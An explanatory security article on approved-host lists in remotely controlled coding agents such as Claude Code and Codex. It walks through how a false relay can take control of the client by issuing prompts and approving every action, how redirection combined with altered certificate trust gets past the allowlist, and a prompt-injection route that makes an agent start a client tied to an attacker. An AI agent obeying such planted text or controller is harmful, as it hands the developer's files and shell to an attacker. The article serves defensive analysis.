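# Client-side allowlists as a security control in coding agents

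## How coding agents are controlled remotely

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work. It reads and edits a project's files, runs commands such as a test suite, checks the results and tries again. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two of the best known. Developers at first controlled both from the machine where the agent ran. In 2026 both companies added a way to control them from another device, usually a phone. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Remote Control feature brings Claude Code to mobile devices* covered Anthropic's launch in February, and OpenAI announced its version in May in *Work with Codex from anywhere* (2026).

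A remotely controlled coding agent has access to a developer's files and receives instructions over a network, so it needs a way to determine whose instructions to follow. One possible safeguard is an approved-host list, built into the agent program, that names the only servers it may connect to for instructions. The protection this list can provide depends on who controls each step between the phone sending the instructions and the machine running the agent.

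The client is the agent program that runs on the user's machine. The controller is whatever sends the client instructions and answers its permission requests, normally an app on the developer's phone. The relay is the vendor's server that passes messages between the phone and the client. The remote-control channel is the connection through which the controller directs the client.

### What the agent does on the machine

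The language model normally runs in a data centre, not on the developer's computer. It produces text, some of which describes actions, and the client carries those actions out. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* describes a loop in which the client calls the model, performs the file reads, edits and tool calls indicated by the model's output, and calls the model again until the task is complete or the user cancels it.

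A coding agent runs commands on the user's machine, under the user's account. The operating system treats these commands as if the user had run them, so they can open whatever the user can, including saved keys and passwords, unless a narrower restriction applies.

Clients commonly limit agents with approval rules, which determine when the client must stop and ask a person, and sandboxes, which determine which files and network connections a running command can reach. Codex has a setting for each. According to Anthropic, Claude Code starts with read-only permissions by default and asks before it edits a file or runs a command. The user can approve an action once or let the client perform it automatically from then on. The client can read files outside the folder where the user started it, but writes only inside that folder. Its sandbox for commands is off until the user turns it on.

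### One session, from the phone to the command and back

A developer who has Claude Code open on an office desktop can continue working from a train using Anthropic's Remote Control feature. Anthropic describes the feature in enough detail to follow how this works.

Before leaving, the developer signs in to the client with a Claude subscription account and turns on Remote Control. The client registers the session with Anthropic's server, then polls the server, repeatedly checking for work. The terminal shows a web address and a QR code. When the developer scans the code, the session opens in the Claude app on the phone.

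On the train, the developer types a request to find out why the login test fails. The phone sends the text to Anthropic's server, which passes it to the client over a streaming connection that stays open for further messages. The client adds the text to the conversation, much as it would if the developer had typed it at the desk, and calls the model. The model's reply contains a request to run the test suite.

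Running a command needs approval, so the client pauses and shows a permission request, which the developer can answer from the phone. The request stays open until somebody answers it. Some other dialogs that the client forwards to the phone close after five minutes by default, and the client continues as though the user had chosen to do nothing. When the developer taps to approve, the answer travels back through the relay and the client runs the tests on the office machine. The output goes to the model, for its next step, and to the phone.

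The agent's work never moves to the cloud, but while Remote Control is connected, Anthropic stores the transcript on its servers, including the record of what the agent's tools did. This keeps the devices in sync and lets the session resume after a network failure.

From the phone, a user can also switch the session to a different model, stop background tasks, and send files that the client downloads to the office machine. Anthropic withholds some terminal features from the phone. At the terminal, a developer can mark a line so that it runs directly in the shell, the program that executes typed commands, but the same line sent from a phone reaches the model as an ordinary message. This restriction is sensible but gives little protection, since the person with the phone can ask the model to run the command and then approve the request.

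### The same hand instructs and approves

A permission request works as a check because the model proposes an action but a person decides whether to allow it. This helps when the model has misunderstood the task, and also against prompt injection, where an attacker plants text in a web page or file and the agent follows it as an instruction.

Permission requests do very little to protect against the person who answers them. An attacker who has taken over the controller's end can tell the agent to copy a folder to an outside server, wait for the permission request, and approve it. The client receives a valid instruction and then a valid approval. The model might refuse a plainly malicious request, but developers copy folders to servers every day, and the attacker has no reason to describe the task as anything else.

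Codex has the same structure. OpenAI's guide *Mastering Codex Remote for engineering* (Ricouard, 2026) calls the phone a "control plane" for work that runs elsewhere. From the phone, the user can start tasks, redirect them midway, and answer requests to run commands, change files, use the network or call connected tools. An approval can apply once, for the current chat, or more broadly. When starting a task, the user can also choose how freely the agent may act without asking.

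OpenAI's *Codex App Server* describes the interface for programs that embed Codex. One connection carries both the message that starts a piece of work and the "accept" or "decline" that answers a permission request. The starting message can also set the approval rule and the sandbox for the work that follows, so the same message can give an order and waive the check on it. (OpenAI there calls the controlling interface the "client" and the agent process the "server", the reverse of the terms defined above.) The document covers interfaces such as Codex's editor extension, so it does not establish exactly what a phone may change.

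Limits that the controller cannot loosen still provide protection during remote control. According to OpenAI's *Remote connections*, sandboxing and other security controls on the computer continue to apply to a remote session. A remote Claude Code session has the protections that the user has already set up locally, and Remote Control adds no sandbox of its own.

A false relay, like a stolen phone, may be able to control the client, because the client acts on what arrives over the remote-control channel. Unless the phone signs its messages with a key that the client can check, the client has no independent way to tell messages the relay passed on from those it made up. A server that took the relay's place would then control the client, regardless of what the developer's phone was doing.

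### OpenAI's relay for Codex

OpenAI released its remote-control feature as a preview for Macs on 14 May 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business release notes* (2026) show that Windows support followed on 29 May. Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026), a page that tracks changes to the product, quotes the 25 June note announcing general availability, with one-to-one pairing by QR code. The newest documentation, OpenAI's *Working on your phone*, calls the feature Remote and places it in the ChatGPT desktop app. To connect, the user opens the connection settings on the computer and scans a code with the phone. The computer must stay awake, online and signed in to the same account and workspace as the phone.

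After that, OpenAI's system divides the work between phone and computer as Anthropic's does. The user sends prompts and approvals from the phone, while files, credentials and the shell stay on the computer. The computer sends back screenshots, terminal output and test results. OpenAI's relay also syncs the state of active sessions across the user's devices.

OpenAI has published less than Anthropic about how the connection works. In its launch announcement, OpenAI describes a "secure relay layer" that keeps machines reachable without exposing them directly to the public internet. This description is consistent with the machine opening the connection to the relay, as Anthropic's client does, but OpenAI does not say so in the announcement.

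The Codex desktop app can also connect to other machines over SSH, the standard protocol for logging in to a remote computer. A phone that controls the app can then direct work on those machines through it, so someone who controls one laptop may also reach a company's development servers.

### Why the machine calls out

For a phone to connect directly to a computer, the computer would have to open a port, a numbered entry point on which a program accepts connections. Anyone on the internet could then try to connect, and the program would have to reject every unauthorized attempt. Home routers and company firewalls usually block incoming connections for this reason, so a developer would have to ask for an exception.

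*Making private MCP servers reachable without making them public* (Kurylenko, 2026) explains OpenAI's reasoning for a related product, which connects OpenAI's services to tools inside a company's network through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking AI systems to outside tools. Kurylenko argues that a public entry point makes access easy by weakening the boundary around the network. OpenAI instead puts a small program next to the private tool, and that program opens an outbound connection and collects waiting requests. It uses long polling, in which the program checks for requests and the server can delay its reply until there is one. Firewalls and company networks already handle outbound web traffic of this kind, and the program can limit the work it collects to what it can process.

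The same reasoning applies to remote control of an agent. If the client always opens the connection, a stranger scanning the internet finds nothing to connect to. But the connection carries traffic both ways, and here the server sends back instructions, so the client must correctly identify the server it has connected to.

### From a name to a trusted connection

Suppose someone in an office opens their bank's website at the made-up host name www.bank.example. A host name is a label that people can remember, but networks deliver data to numeric addresses, so the laptop first has to translate the name into an address, such as 192.0.2.10. This is called name lookup. The laptop may find the address in a small table of its own, which its administrator can edit. Otherwise it asks a resolver, a server that the office or its internet provider typically runs to answer such requests. The resolver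 relies on records that the bank publishes. The laptop then sends its data to the address it receives, but the lookup does not prove who owns the machine there.

Many offices also use a proxy, a server that makes connections on behalf of other machines. The laptop then connects to the proxy and sends it the name of the site to reach, and the proxy commonly does the lookup. The user or the employer controls the laptop settings that determine whether it uses a proxy and which one.

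Next the laptop sets up an encrypted connection, usually with TLS (Transport Layer Security). HTTPS is ordinary web traffic carried inside TLS. Encryption stops anyone in between from reading or altering the data, but the machine at the far end could still be an impostor. TLS therefore includes server authentication, in which the server proves that it may use its name.

To prove its identity, the server presents a certificate, a signed document that ties the name www.bank.example to a public key. It then signs data from this particular connection with the matching private key, which only the bank should hold. Anyone can easily copy the certificate, but they cannot produce that signature without the private key. The laptop checks the signature, who issued the certificate, whether it has expired, and whether it covers the name the laptop requested.

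The issuer is a certificate authority, an organisation that confirms that an applicant controls a name before signing a certificate for it. The maker of the operating system or browser supplies each machine's list of trusted authorities, and some programs include their own. An administrator can add to the list, often for good reasons. A company may issue certificates for its internal servers, or run a proxy that decrypts traffic, inspects it and re-encrypts it under the company's own certificate. Kurylenko mentions that OpenAI's tunnel had to support private certificate authorities and outbound proxies in ordinary company networks.

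These checks don't use the numeric address. If a faulty lookup sends the laptop to the wrong machine, the connection should fail, because that machine won't have both an acceptable certificate for the bank's name and the matching private key. The checks depend on the name the laptop requested, on the bank keeping its key secret, and on the list of trusted issuers stored on the laptop.

A client goes through the same steps to reach its relay. Anthropic notes that a proxy, VPN or firewall on the user's network can refuse the connection, and the client tries to report whether the refusal came from that network or from beyond it. A client with an approved-host list also checks the host name against that list.

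### The vendor's service and the user's machine

Whether a remote-control channel is secure depends on what it should protect. It may need to protect the vendor's service, including accounts, the computing capacity that subscribers pay for, other customers' sessions, and the vendor's rules about who may use the feature. The attacker in that case may be a paying customer with complete control of the computer they are using. The channel may also need to protect the user's machine, including its source code, credentials and shell, from an outsider who wants the client to accept them as its controller.

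Anthropic's client authenticates to the relay with several short-lived credentials, each valid for a single purpose, so an attacker who steals one gains little. These credentials let the vendor reject a fake client, but they don't protect a client that has connected to a fake server. The client detects a fake server by checking the server's certificate.

A developer who changes their own client to take instructions from a server they run at home may be breaking the vendor's rules, but their machine is unharmed, since they own it and chose the change. If an outsider makes the same change without the developer knowing, the outsider can reach everything the developer's account can reach. The connection could be byte-for-byte identical in both cases. The difference is whether the developer consented, which can't be determined from the host name.

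An attacker might steal the developer's account and steer the session from another phone through the genuine relay. An approved-host list would not block this, because every hostname and certificate is correct. The machine is in just as much danger, and a defence against this theft has to check the account and the phone, as Anthropic's optional enrolment of trusted devices does.

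## Why a check inside the client can be removed

An approved-host list is part of the client, which runs on a computer that the vendor doesn't control. Anyone who can change the program can add a host to the list or delete the check. Engineers knew about this problem long before coding agents existed, mostly from systems in which a server trusted its clients too much.

### A server that trusts its clients

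MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of the kinds of mistake that make software insecure. The entry *CWE-602*, "client-side enforcement of server-side security", covers products in which a server relies on the client to enforce protections for the server. An attacker who modifies the client can skip those protections.

MITRE's example is a small program that stores people's addresses. The server accepts two commands. AUTH carries a user name and password, which the server checks before replying with the result. CHANGE-ADDRESS carries a user name and a new address, and the server updates that user's record. The client sends AUTH first and sends CHANGE-ADDRESS only if the login succeeds.

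With an unmodified client, nobody can change an address without a password. But an attacker can delete the part of the client that sends AUTH, then send CHANGE-ADDRESS with Alice's name. The server changes the address without having received Alice's password, because its programmer assumed that the client would already have handled the login.

The password check rejects every wrong password, but the server only sends the result to the client and doesn't use it afterwards. Only the client requires a successful login before a change of address, and the attacker, who controls the client, can remove that requirement.

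MITRE recommends repeating every client-side security check on the server. Here the server would have to remember who had logged in and compare that name with the one in CHANGE-ADDRESS. Requiring any successful login wouldn't be enough, since the attacker could log in under their own name and then submit Alice's. MITRE also warns about this variation, in which an attacker leaves the client's checks in place and changes the values after the checks have passed.

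Repeating the check on the server works because the attacker can rewrite their own client but not the server. The trust boundary lies between the two machines, so the attacker can't remove the server's copy of the check.

The mistake is common. GCVE's *Client-Side Enforcement of Server-Side Security*, a page in a public database of software flaws, lists 285 vulnerabilities. One from 13 October 2026 concerns RUGGEDCOM CROSSBOW, a product for managing industrial devices. Its server did not properly check requests to schedule certain operations, so a logged-in user with minimal privileges could schedule operations they weren't authorized to order. MITRE also cites OT:ICEFALL, a 2022 study that reported 56 vulnerabilities in industrial control products from ten vendors. Several of the vendors had left authentication to the client.

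### What a check needs in order to hold

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The danger was that a malicious user with a legitimate account could write and run programs, and might use them to take over the operating system. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out what a defence against such a user would need. This attacker closely resembles someone who can run code locally on a developer's laptop.

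Anderson's answer was the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the program's user may do. The mechanism that does this must meet three requirements. It must be tamper-proof, or an attacker can change its decisions. The system must invoke it on every attempt. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

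Anderson applied these requirements to a commercial system of the time, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which was a kind of reference monitor. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the reference monitor would not have met the requirements either, because it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. As evidence that the system was open to tampering, Anderson mentioned only that several teams had already broken into it.

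An approved-host list inside a client does badly on the same test, and worst on tampering. The client is stored as files on the user's disk and loaded into the computer's memory when it runs, and the machine's owner can alter both. Other programs running under the owner's account often can too, including commands the agent runs, unless a sandbox confines them. An administrator can install the client where ordinary accounts can't write, which protects the installed copy but doesn't by itself stop someone from running a different one.

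A vendor might add code that checks for changes to the client. This makes the attacker's job more tedious, but the attacker can still remove both the new code and the allowlist because they sit in the same files.

Whether the check always runs is harder to judge from outside. The allowlist applies only where the client's programmers added the check. A client might contact a server when a session begins, again after a network failure, and when downloading a file that the user sent from a phone, and a programmer could forget the check in one of those places. MITRE recommends managing trust in one central place for this reason.

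Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* made the requirement a general principle called complete mediation, under which the system must check every access to every object for authority. An approved-host list falls short of this even if the programmers forget nothing, because the client consults the list when it opens a connection, while the harm would come from instructions that arrive later. Checking only at the start is defensible if server authentication ties the whole connection to the approved name, but then the certificate provides most of the protection. Redirection can also put the wrong machine behind an approved name without any change to the client.

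The approved-host list also restricts only the client that applies it. Another program on the same laptop can connect to any server that the operating system and the network allow, take instructions from it and run commands under the same account. Anderson's monitor, by contrast, controlled all programs' access to everything they might use.

Comparing a name with a short list may take only a few lines of code, which are easy to inspect. Saltzer and Schroeder explain that somebody has to inspect such code line by line, because normal users don't try to get in where they shouldn't and so won't expose a mistake that opens an unwanted way in. But nothing separates those few lines from the rest of the client, and an attacker who uses a flaw elsewhere to run code inside the program can change what the comparison returns. Anderson held that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security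 mechanism and must meet the same standard. By that reasoning, a reviewer would have to verify the entire client and every library it loads.

The allowlist follows another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, fail-safe defaults: a system should refuse anything not explicitly permitted. The client therefore refuses a server the vendor never considered, which a blocklist would let through. This is a good reason to prefer an allowlist, but the protection ends if someone removes the check from the client.

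Failing a test for military computers is not enough reason to dismiss the list. Anderson wrote that a similar criticism applied to every other commercial system then available. The requirements are also meant for an attacker who can run programs on the machine, and many attackers can't. Someone who can only send a developer a misleading link, hoping the client will connect to the wrong server, can't edit the client, so an intact list may work well against them.

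### When the server is the attacker

The approved-host list is a poor example of CWE-602, although the argument so far has treated it as one. In MITRE's address program, a malicious client harms the server. A coding agent's list mainly protects against the opposite case, in which a malicious server would gain control of the user's files and shell.

The client is a natural place for a check that protects the user's machine. For example, a web browser decides whether a bank's certificate is valid, rather than leaving that to the server, because the server's honesty is in doubt. Users could disable this check, but they would mostly harm themselves.

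One of the real flaws that MITRE lists under CWE-602 also exposed a client to its server, by letting the server change the client's configuration and overwrite any file. This flaw fits the entry's definition poorly and is much closer to what a false controller could do to a coding agent.

The usual remedy does not carry over directly. If an attacker has altered a client to take instructions from the attacker's own server, the client no longer contacts the vendor's relay for instructions, so a check added to the relay would never run. The attacker could run the same check on their own server but has no reason to. In the address example, the attacker had to go through the honest server to get what they wanted, but here they want access to the developer's machine, which they can reach without going through the honest server.

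More usefully, MITRE also recommends strong authentication and integrity checking where two sides need to trust each other, to make sure that what arrives comes from a trusted source. For a client, that means verifying the server's certificate and, ideally, checking that each instruction came from the user's phone. These checks also run in the client, so an altered client can skip them. They are still better than comparing names, because an attacker who has not altered the client would need a secret key to get past them.

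An allowlist meant to protect the vendor's service is a textbook instance of CWE-602, client-side enforcement of server-side security. The check runs on the customer's computer, so the customer can remove it. The vendor can respond by withholding whatever the client still needs from its servers, such as access to the model. To know whether the client is genuine, the vendor would need something like attestation, which is signed evidence of what software a device is running.

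The same allowlist can therefore be a reasonable safeguard for the user but a weak one for the vendor. In both cases it depends on the client being the vendor's unaltered program, and a user who gets an altered copy from someone else may not know it has been changed.

### The altered Claude Code extension

On 29 October 2026, developers who installed Anthropic's Claude Code extension through Cursor, a popular code editor built on Microsoft's VS Code, could receive a copy that an attacker had modified. The extension lets developers use Claude Code inside the editor. The company behind Cursor runs its own marketplace for extensions, which are add-ons that give an editor new features.

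Cursor's *Security notice*, published that day, identified the altered version as 2.1.313. It had been on the marketplace from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. Cursor later added version 2.1.312 to the warning.

Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* traces the attack to an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, a supplier of AI computing services, and that Fireworks had exposed. The key opened a store of records from past coding-agent sessions. A few of those records contained credentials that nobody had removed, and the attacker used them to reach some of Cursor's internal tools. There the attacker found another credential, which let them place modified copies of the extension in the marketplace's cache, which holds the copies that users download. The attacker did not need to break into Anthropic, and Open VSX, the registry that supplies the marketplace,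 never held the malicious files.

The modification was small. Hall (2026), in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise*, examined the altered copy for the security company Phorion and found extra code at the beginning of one file. The code ran as soon as the editor loaded that file, before the extension's normal start-up, so the developer did not have to click on anything. The rest, including the interface and the routines for starting and stopping, looked like the standard extension, so a developer trying it out would probably have seen Claude Code working as usual.

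The added code collected details about the machine and sent them to the attacker. It also tried to set up persistent SSH access for the attacker. Cursor found that the SSH setup would have failed on most machines because the code had errors and turning on the SSH service requires administrator rights. Even on those machines, the code installed the attacker's SSH key and a program that kept trying to connect to the attacker's server. Removing the extension did not necessarily remove the key or the program.

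Cursor put the number of users at 5,000 at most. It first described them as "affected", but later said they had requested particular cached versions that day and "potentially received" the malicious one. The figure is therefore an upper limit on how many users received the altered copy, and an attacker could probably have logged in to far fewer machines.

Hall's advisory, which appeared the next day, called the incident a compromise of the official extension. That description fits what users saw but is misleading about where the alteration happened. Rojas (2026) reported in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* that the altered copy carried Anthropic's genuine extension identifier. Microsoft confirmed that neither its own marketplace nor npm, a registry for JavaScript packages, had distributed the malicious packages. Depending on which marketplace they used,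 developers could therefore request the official extension by its correct name and receive the altered copy.

The incident shows that an outsider can put an altered client on other people's machines without their knowledge, and that the alteration can leave nearly everything else in place. For an attacker with that access, removing a host check would have been as easy as adding a login key. None of these accounts mentions an approved-host list or an attack on remote control, so the incident is not an example of someone deleting such a list.

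If the extension had contained a flawless approved-host list, the attacker would not have needed to remove it. According to Hall, an extension runs with the permissions of the editor and of the person using it, so the added code could reach local files, source code and developer tools. The code contacted the attacker's server through its own connection, which the list would not have checked.

The altered program could not have verified its own integrity, because the attacker's code ran first. Something outside the program has to compare it with what the vendor released. After the attack, Cursor did this for all the other extensions in its marketplace and confirmed that they were authentic before it rebuilt the store.

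### What client-side checks are good for

MITRE considers client-side checks worth keeping even though they add little to a server's security. Users can learn from them what kind of input is valid. The checks also catch accidental errors before they reach the server, which saves the server some work, though usually not much.

An approved-host list offers similar help. A developer may mistype a server's name, or a company may leave a test server's address in a configuration file that it later copies to everyone's laptop. With the list, the client can stop immediately and show which name it refused. Otherwise, it might fail in a confusing way, or it might connect and start taking instructions from a server nobody meant to use.

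MITRE also points out that client-side checks can help reveal an attack. If a server receives something that the client should have rejected, somebody may have tampered with the client. In the address program, a server that checks for a CHANGE-ADDRESS without a login can treat it as a strong hint of tampering. Approved-host lists provide only part of this benefit, because connections to other hosts don't reach the vendor's server. But an intact client can record each host name it refuses, and a company that collects those records may notice that something on a laptop keeps trying to send the client to an unfamiliar server.

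Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished security from what they called mistake prevention. Many computers of their day had no real protection against a determined user, but had features that stopped people from doing damage by accident. Anyone who got past those features had probably done so deliberately. Saltzer and Schroeder still thought it would be a mistake to claim that such systems provided any security.

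## How redirection gets past a list of approved domains

According to Willison (2026), in *Claude Code Remote Control*, Anthropic launched the feature on 24 February 2026. Five weeks later, the security company Origin reported that anyone who could start the client could also choose which server controlled it. Anthropic then added a list of approved hosts, which Origin also examined.

### From any server to five names

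Holmwood (2026), in *All Your Claude Are Belong To Us*, traced the problem to the way the client runs several sessions at once. In most modes the client appeared to use addresses fixed in its code. But to serve several remote sessions, a main process starts up to 32 others and gives each one the address of the server to contact. Anthropic had not documented this way of passing an address, but any person or program able to start the client could use it.

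The client did not check the address against anything, and it would open an unencrypted connection to any server. On an encrypted connection, it made the ordinary certificate check, which only established that the server was entitled to use its name, and the attacker had chosen that name. Holmwood built a server that stood in for the relay, sent prompts and approved every action the agent requested. Such a server could also tell the client to stop requesting approval. Holmwood thought this did little more than reduce traffic, since the same server gave all the answers.

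Leaving Remote Control switched off did not make an organisation any safer, because the client accepted an address at launch whatever the user's plan or settings. The evidence for all this is good, because Holmwood worked it out from the compiled Windows program and could then compare it with the original source code, which Anthropic's published package had included on 30 March.

The flaw did not let an outsider into a machine, but Holmwood worried about what an intruder could do once inside, using a program that was already installed, that the owner trusted, and that could work out for itself how to collect login tokens or summarise a mailbox. An attacker might also use a prompt injection to make a running agent start a second client connected to the attacker's server, so that one planted text gave the attacker continuing control of the machine. Anthropic closed the report because the attack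 required local code execution, but still changed the client.

Some people had used the same undocumented ability for legitimate purposes. OSTechNix described The Companion, a browser interface for Claude Code that depended on this ability, and warned that the tool would stop working if Anthropic removed it.

By early May, newer builds of the client accepted only five host names, listed in their code, and required encryption. Kaplan (2026) found that a client given any other server stopped immediately, as reported in *All Your Claude Are Belong To Us*, a follow-up that Origin published on 7 May. Redirection still worked because someone who controlled the client's environment could make a connection addressed to an approved name reach a different server.

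Anthropic may have changed the list since then, but its release notes are a poor guide to whether it did. The additions and changes that Anthropic (2026) listed for 30 October to 10 November don't mention the list, but neither do those for mid-April to the end of May, about the time the client acquired it. One November change slightly limits what a false controller can do, because a connected device can no longer move a session to another folder. Anthropic describes Remote Control's transport security in its documentation as the same as that of any other Claude Code session, which suggests that the channel relies on ordinary certificates.

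### A name on a list is not a machine

Call the name of the requested server n and the approved-host list L. The client checks that

n ∈ L,

meaning that n is one of the names in L. But the user needs to know something about a machine. If m is the machine that answers and V is the set of machines that belong to the vendor, the security goal is

m ∈ V.

An allowlist checks the domain name in a request, but name lookup determines which computer the client contacts. Suppose the list contains the made-up name relay.vendor.example, which normally resolves to the vendor's machine at 192.0.2.10. If the lookup instead returns 198.51.100.7, an address that belongs to an attacker, the request still passes the check because the client is still asking for relay.vendor.example.

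Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop app, had a flaw of this kind in how it connected to remote machines over SSH. An SSH program normally keeps a file of known servers and their public keys, and compares the stored key with the one the server presents. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-44467 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, some versions of the app only looked for the host name in that file and never compared the keys. If the developer had used a server before, someone running a rogue Wi-Fi network could present any key and intercept the session. The entry lists a severity score of 7.4 out of 10. Version 1.4304.0 fixed the flaw.

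That app had a list of approved names but, in effect, no way to check that the machine it reached matched the name. The May version of Claude Code was better protected because it also required encryption and, by default, checked the server's certificate.

### Who decides each step

Which machine receives data sent to an approved domain name depends on the name lookup, the route the data takes, server authentication, and the integrity of the program that performs the checks. The vendor controls part of each, and other people control the rest.

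The vendor publishes the address for its domain name, but whoever controls the laptop's own address table, the resolver or the proxy can supply a different one. Anthropic says that since 6 November 2026, settings files can no longer determine whether the proxy looks up addresses in sessions where the software hosting Claude Code manages the network.

A connection's route depends on whoever runs the networks it crosses and whoever configures the client's proxy. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code follows standard proxy settings, which it can read from environment variables or settings files. Companies rely on this. SurePath AI, which helps companies intercept Claude Code traffic, recommends that they distribute a central settings file, which individual users can't override, to send the client through a proxy and specify which certificate to accept. So when a connection goes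 somewhere other than the vendor's machine, that is often what the employer intended, and the client has no obvious way to tell an employer's proxy from an attacker's.

In server authentication, the vendor decides which machines hold its private keys, and certificate authorities decide who can get a certificate for a name. But the machine's configuration determines which authorities the client trusts. Anthropic explains that, by default, the client trusts a Mozilla-maintained set of authorities bundled with the program, plus every authority in the operating system's store. According to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), the company made trusting the system's store the default on 10 April so that inspection proxies would work without extra set-up. An administrator can add an authority to that store, and a user can configure the client to trust others.

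That change came nine days after Holmwood's report, though there is no sign that the two were connected. The approved-host list reduced the number of names the client would accept, but the new default increased the number of parties who could vouch for those names. A user can restrict the client to the set of parties that comes with it, but this restriction is a setting, so someone else who can change settings can remove it.

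All of these checks also depend on an unaltered client, so whoever can change the program decides whether they happen at all.

### Why a false address is not enough

Let T be the set of certificate authorities that the client accepts. If server authentication succeeds, the client knows that m holds the private key for a certificate that names n and that comes from an authority in T. To get from there to m ∈ V, it needs three assumptions:

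- every name in L belongs to the vendor;
- no authority in T gives a certificate for n to anyone else;
- the vendor keeps the matching private keys on its own machines.

If these conditions hold, only the vendor's machines can answer successfully. An attacker can't change that by altering only the lookup or the route, because the conditions don't depend on either.

Suppose an attacker runs the Wi-Fi in a café and has sent the developer's client to their own machine at 198.51.100.7. That machine must now present a certificate. If it presents a valid one for attacker.example, the client will reject it because the client asked for relay.vendor.example. A copy of the vendor's real certificate would be useless without the matching private key. The attacker could also create their own certificate authority and issue a certificate for relay.vendor.example. The name would match and the signature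 would verify, but the client would still refuse the certificate because the attacker's authority isn't in T.

The attacker could also forward the encrypted data unchanged to the real relay and learn roughly how much the developer was sending and when. Or the attacker could block the connection, which would be a nuisance but give no control over the agent.

If the attacker can also add their authority to T, the client will accept the home-made certificate. Every check succeeds: n is on the list, the certificate names n, an accepted authority issued it, and the server holds the private key. The client works as designed and still connects to the attacker's server. Turning off certificate checks altogether has the same effect as adding everyone to T, and Holmwood noted in April that the machine's configuration allowed this.

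The protection therefore depends on certificate trust, which someone with access to the machine can configure. An attacker needs to change both where the connection goes and which certificates the client trusts. Changing only the trust settings would achieve nothing, since the connection would still reach the vendor's real server.

The client still needs the list in addition to server authentication. Authentication verifies that a machine matches a name, and the list verifies that the name belongs to the vendor. Without the list, an attacker can register attacker.example, obtain an ordinary certificate for it, and start the client with that name, all without touching T.

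### Four attackers and three designs

How much a list of approved domains helps depends on what the attacker can already do. The table compares four attackers. The first controls only the network, such as a café's Wi-Fi. The second can start programs under the developer's account, perhaps after a malicious download. The third has administrator rights on the machine, and the fourth can alter the client itself.

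The three designs are the April 2026 client, which had no list; the May client, which had a list and used ordinary certificates; and a client with a list and a built-in vendor public key, which it uses to check either the server or the instructions. "Succeeds" means that the attacker ends up controlling a client on the developer's machine.

| Attacker | No list | List with ordinary certificates | List with a built-in vendor key, or instructions signed under one |
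|---|---|---|---|
| On the network only | Fails if the connection is encrypted, unless an accepted authority makes a mistake | Fails unless an accepted authority makes a mistake | Fails even if an authority makes a mistake |
| Able to start programs as the user | Succeeds by naming their own server | Succeeds by changing the route and the certificate trust of the client they start | Has to run altered or different code |
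| Administrator | Succeeds by naming their own server | Succeeds by changing the lookup or the route, and certificate trust, for the whole machine | Has to alter or replace the client, and has the rights to do so |
| Able to alter the client | Succeeds | Succeeds by removing the list or the certificate check | Succeeds by removing the check or replacing the key |

The list adds very little against an attacker on the network, because encryption and certificates already protect the connection. The May version improved security by refusing unencrypted connections, but only for clients that someone had started without encryption, a choice an attacker on the network couldn't make for them.

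In April, an attacker who could start programs as the user had to supply one address. In May, they also had to arrange a route and change certificate trust. Each extra change is another chance for the attacker to make a mistake or for monitoring software to detect them. But these are all configuration changes, so the attacker doesn't need administrator rights if the client accepts them from the person who starts it.

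The list does stop somebody who can influence only the address. In Holmwood's example of prompt injection, the planted text has to get the agent to start another client with an attacker's address. With a list, the text also has to get the agent to change the new client's network and certificate settings. If Claude Code asks the developer to approve that command, the extra changes may look suspicious. The benefit is modest, and it disappears if the developer has already let the agent run such commands without asking.

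An administrator can make the same changes for every account on the machine, including for clients that other people start. In many companies the administrator is the employer, which may make these changes to inspect traffic. The table does not distinguish a legitimate administrator from someone who has stolen an administrator's password.

### Moving the decision from configuration into code

In what is usually called certificate or key pinning, the vendor builds its own public key, or a short fingerprint of it, into the client. The client makes the usual certificate check and also requires the server to prove that it holds the matching private key. In effect, this replaces the large set T, which many people can add to, with one key that settings can't change. The attacker's authority can still issue a certificate for relay.vendor.example, but the certificate will contain the wrong key.

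The comparison with the built-in key only works if it is independent of the ordinary certificate check. If the same setting turns off both, the vendor has gained almost nothing, because the outcome still depends on configuration.

If the vendor's relay signs each instruction, the client can check the message itself as well as the connection. Before acting, the client verifies the signature with a public key in its own code. It then matters much less which machines handled the message on the way, because a machine without the private key can delay or drop an instruction but can't write a valid one. Claude Code already checks some of what it receives in addition to the connection. Anthropic notes that since 31 October 2026 the client has refused a stored copy of an organisation's server-managed settings if the copy fails verification.

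The signature has to cover more than the words of the message. If it covers only the word "approve", an attacker who records a developer's signed approval of a test run can send it again when the agent asks to delete a folder. A sound design would sign the approval together with the session, the exact action the developer saw, and a number that the client accepts only once.

The developer's phone, rather than the relay, could sign the messages. Unlike a relay signature, this would protect the client even from someone who had broken into the relay. But the client must first get the phone's public key, and if that key comes through the relay, a false relay can supply a false key. The QR code that a developer scans at the desk could prevent this. The phone reads the code directly from the computer's screen, so the code could carry a secret that the relay never sees, and the phone could use that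 secret to prove to the client that its key is genuine.

Anthropic already has part of what this would need. Under its optional Trusted Devices scheme, each enrolled phone, browser or desktop app has its own credential, and Anthropic stores the device's public key. Anthropic presents the scheme as a condition for viewing or steering sessions, but doesn't describe a signature that the client on the developer's machine checks itself.

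Phone signatures alone would not stop an attacker who can start the client, because that attacker could pair their own phone. To produce the result in the table, the phone's key has to trace back to the key in the program, for example through a vendor-signed statement that this phone belongs to this account.

A built-in key takes away the easier option of changing the configuration, though a determined attacker can still alter the client or run a different program. Changing the configuration is a supported operation that leaves the vendor's program untouched, so a tool that compares the installed client with the official release will find nothing wrong, and the change will normally survive an update. Altering the code breaks the vendor's signature, if the program has one, and an update may overwrite the alteration. Companies that allow only approved software to run can also block the altered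 copy.

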